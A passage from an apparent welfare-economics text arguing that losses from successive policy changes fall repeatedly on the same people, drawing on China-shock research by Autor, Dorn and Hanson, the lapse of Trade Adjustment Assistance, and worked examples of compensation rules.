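| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 19% |
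| 10 | 10 | 5.5% |
| 25 | 25 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.015% |

If every change had to leave no agent worse off, the agents would make none of these changes and all stay at zero. Anyone who expected the pattern in the table would have a strong reason to give up the protection of that rule. Calabresi accepts that treating winners and losers alike may be justified when they really are random or when nobody can tell who they will be.

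The argument depends heavily on that randomness. Suppose half of all agents still lose from each change, but the same tenth are always among them. After 25 changes the average gain is still 25, so someone who watches only the total would see no difference, but each agent in that tenth has lost 25 and the others have gained about 31 on average.

An agent can end up worse off even if it gains from some of the changes. With these figures, it loses on average if its chance of losing from each change is more than 75%. At 80%, its expected net loss after 25 changes is 5.

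The size and timing of losses matter too. If an agent loses 40 instead of 1 in its first change, it will need 40 average changes to recover. At one change a year, a worker who loses a career at 50 may not live long enough. The argument also assumes that a loss doesn't make later losses more likely, which would be false if people who lose a good job have to take a less secure one.

### What happened to workers exposed to import competition

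International trade is a good test of the long-run argument, because economists often cite it as a change whose gains exceed its losses. Over the past decade or so, David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and others have studied how the rapid growth of Chinese exports affected American workers.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues, in *Trade Adjustment* (2014), used Social Security records to follow individual workers from 1992 to 2007. They compared otherwise similar people whose industries faced different increases in Chinese imports. To separate the effect of Chinese competition from changes in American demand, they used the growth of Chinese imports in other rich countries to predict their growth in the United States.

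Over the whole period, a manufacturing worker at the 75th percentile of exposure to imports earned less than one at the 25th, by an amount equal to 46% of a year's initial income. Workers with low initial wages lost more. They tended to move from one manufacturing industry to another, where later increases in imports affected them again. High-wage workers were better able to change employers without losing much, and those who left a job were more likely to leave manufacturing.

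A low-wage worker who lost from one increase in imports was more likely than a high-wage worker to be exposed to the next, which is direct evidence that losses from successive changes are not independent.

In *The China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2016) reported that offsetting job gains in other American industries had not yet appeared. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) extended the evidence to 2019, using data on individual workers to follow both the areas exposed to Chinese competition and the people who had worked in manufacturing there in 2000. They found that the offsetting jobs eventually arrived but mostly went to people other than those manufacturing workers.

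By 2019 the exposed areas had gained more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost within it, relative to less exposed areas. Most of that recovery came after 2014. The new jobs were mainly in services such as health care, education and retail, and many were poorly paid. Young people starting work and immigrants taking their first American job filled most of them.

The table shows how exposure affected where the original manufacturing workers were employed in 2019. Each figure is the change in percentage points for one additional standard deviation of exposure. The standard deviation measures how much exposure typically differs between areas.

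| Place of work in 2019 | Effect of greater exposure |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing, same area | −1.19 |
| Outside manufacturing, same area | +2.49 |
| Any job in another area | −1.63 |

Exposed workers became less likely to take a job elsewhere, so those who bore the losses were not using the threat of exit. Their employment rate fell by almost 1 percentage point by 2010 and had mostly recovered by 2019. But workers who started in better-paying manufacturing industries often ended up in industries that paid similar people less. Those who started in lower-paying ones had recovered only about half of their lost employment and were less likely to move up to a better-paying industry.

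These comparisons show only how exposed workers and areas fared relative to less exposed ones, and lower prices for imported goods may have benefited both. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) included those benefits and found that, even with high estimates of what consumers gained, average real income had probably fallen in a substantial fraction of areas.

A worker who lost from trade may have gained from other policies, such as better roads or cheaper medicine, and none of these studies adds up every change in a person's life. But they show that losses from one large change can last for two decades and fall repeatedly on the same people. Anyone who relies on other policies to make up for those losses needs evidence that those policies reach the same workers.

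### What became of the compensation

The United States also had a programme to help these workers, Trade Adjustment Assistance, so the long-run argument didn't have to rely on luck alone. The programme offered retraining, help with relocation and up to 130 weeks of income support to people who lost work because of imports or offshoring. Workers aged 50 or over could get a supplement if their new job paid less. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Firms*, Congress historically renewed and expanded such programmes alongside laws that reduced tariffs.

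The programme is now closing. The U.S. Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* explains that the programme's authorisation lapsed and that the department stopped investigating new petitions on 1 July 2022. Workers covered by earlier petitions keep their rights to benefits. Funding fell from $790 million in 2017 to $47 million in 2026, and the department has requested $28.8 million for 2027.

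Workers have continued to apply. United Steelworkers' *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024) counted 995 pending petitions covering 150,058 workers on 9 December 2024. A parallel programme for firms has also stopped taking petitions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade adjustment assistance regulations removed* reports that the Department of Commerce will delete that programme's regulations in September 2028.

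A bill to renew the assistance has 29 sponsors, all Democrats, and has not advanced since the House sent it to a committee on 4 March 2026, according to LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026).

Delay can also reduce the value of compensation. The U.S. Department of Labor says workers have historically done better the sooner they began training after losing their jobs. Many of the workers whose results it measured in 2025 had qualified for the programme years before they joined. Of those who left the programme, 73.9% were employed two quarters later, below the target of 76.1%.

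Congress can let the assistance expire without reversing earlier trade agreements. Workers who accepted lower tariffs in return for help therefore had no guarantee that the help would last as long as the competition.

### Rules that allow some losses

A designer who finds the condition too restrictive can still limit who loses and by how much. One way is to apply the condition to a package of changes instead of to each change.

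| Change | Ada | Ben | Cy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +4 | −1 | +1 | +4 |
| Second | −1 | +4 | 0 | +3 |
| Third | 0 | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Package | +3 | +2 | +4 | +9 |

Each change hurts somebody, but the package benefits all three. The designer should also check that every part of the package raises W. Otherwise someone could add a fourth change of (−2, −1, +1), which lowers the total by 2. The package would still benefit everyone, at (+1, +1, +5), but Ada and Ben would be better off without the addition. The parts also need to be tied together so that repealing one repeals the rest, because a later government may otherwise repeal only the part that compensated the losers. Congress could have reduced this risk by making tariff cuts expire if the assistance did.

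Another rule, like Kiremitci and colleagues' procedure, guarantees each agent a minimum, but sets it below the agent's current position. With a minimum of 3 each, Ada and Ben may move from (9, 1) to (8, 8). A rich agent can still lose a lot under this rule, so it protects people from poverty better than it protects their plans. A designer who gives everyone the same minimum utility must compare levels of utility between people, which a utilitarian need not do. A minimum income avoids this comparison but ignores differences in need, such as the cost of a disability.

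A designer can instead compensate only losses above a threshold. Suppose a new rail timetable is worth £1 million a year to some passengers but costs 10,000 others £20 each and another 100 people £5,000 each. The losses total £700,000, so the net gain is £300,000. If handling each claim costs £50, compensating everyone would cost £505,000 in administration, more than the net gain. Compensating only the 100 people with large losses would cost £5,000 to administer and leave a net gain of £295,000.

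The 10,000 people who lose £20 each get nothing. The long-run argument is most plausible for small losses like theirs, which other changes can easily make up for, and least plausible for the 100 people who would each have to recover £5,000. But small losses can add up if they keep falling on the same people, so an authority would need to apply the threshold to each person's total losses over several years, not to each change separately. Someone just below the threshold would still have a reason to exaggerate their losses.
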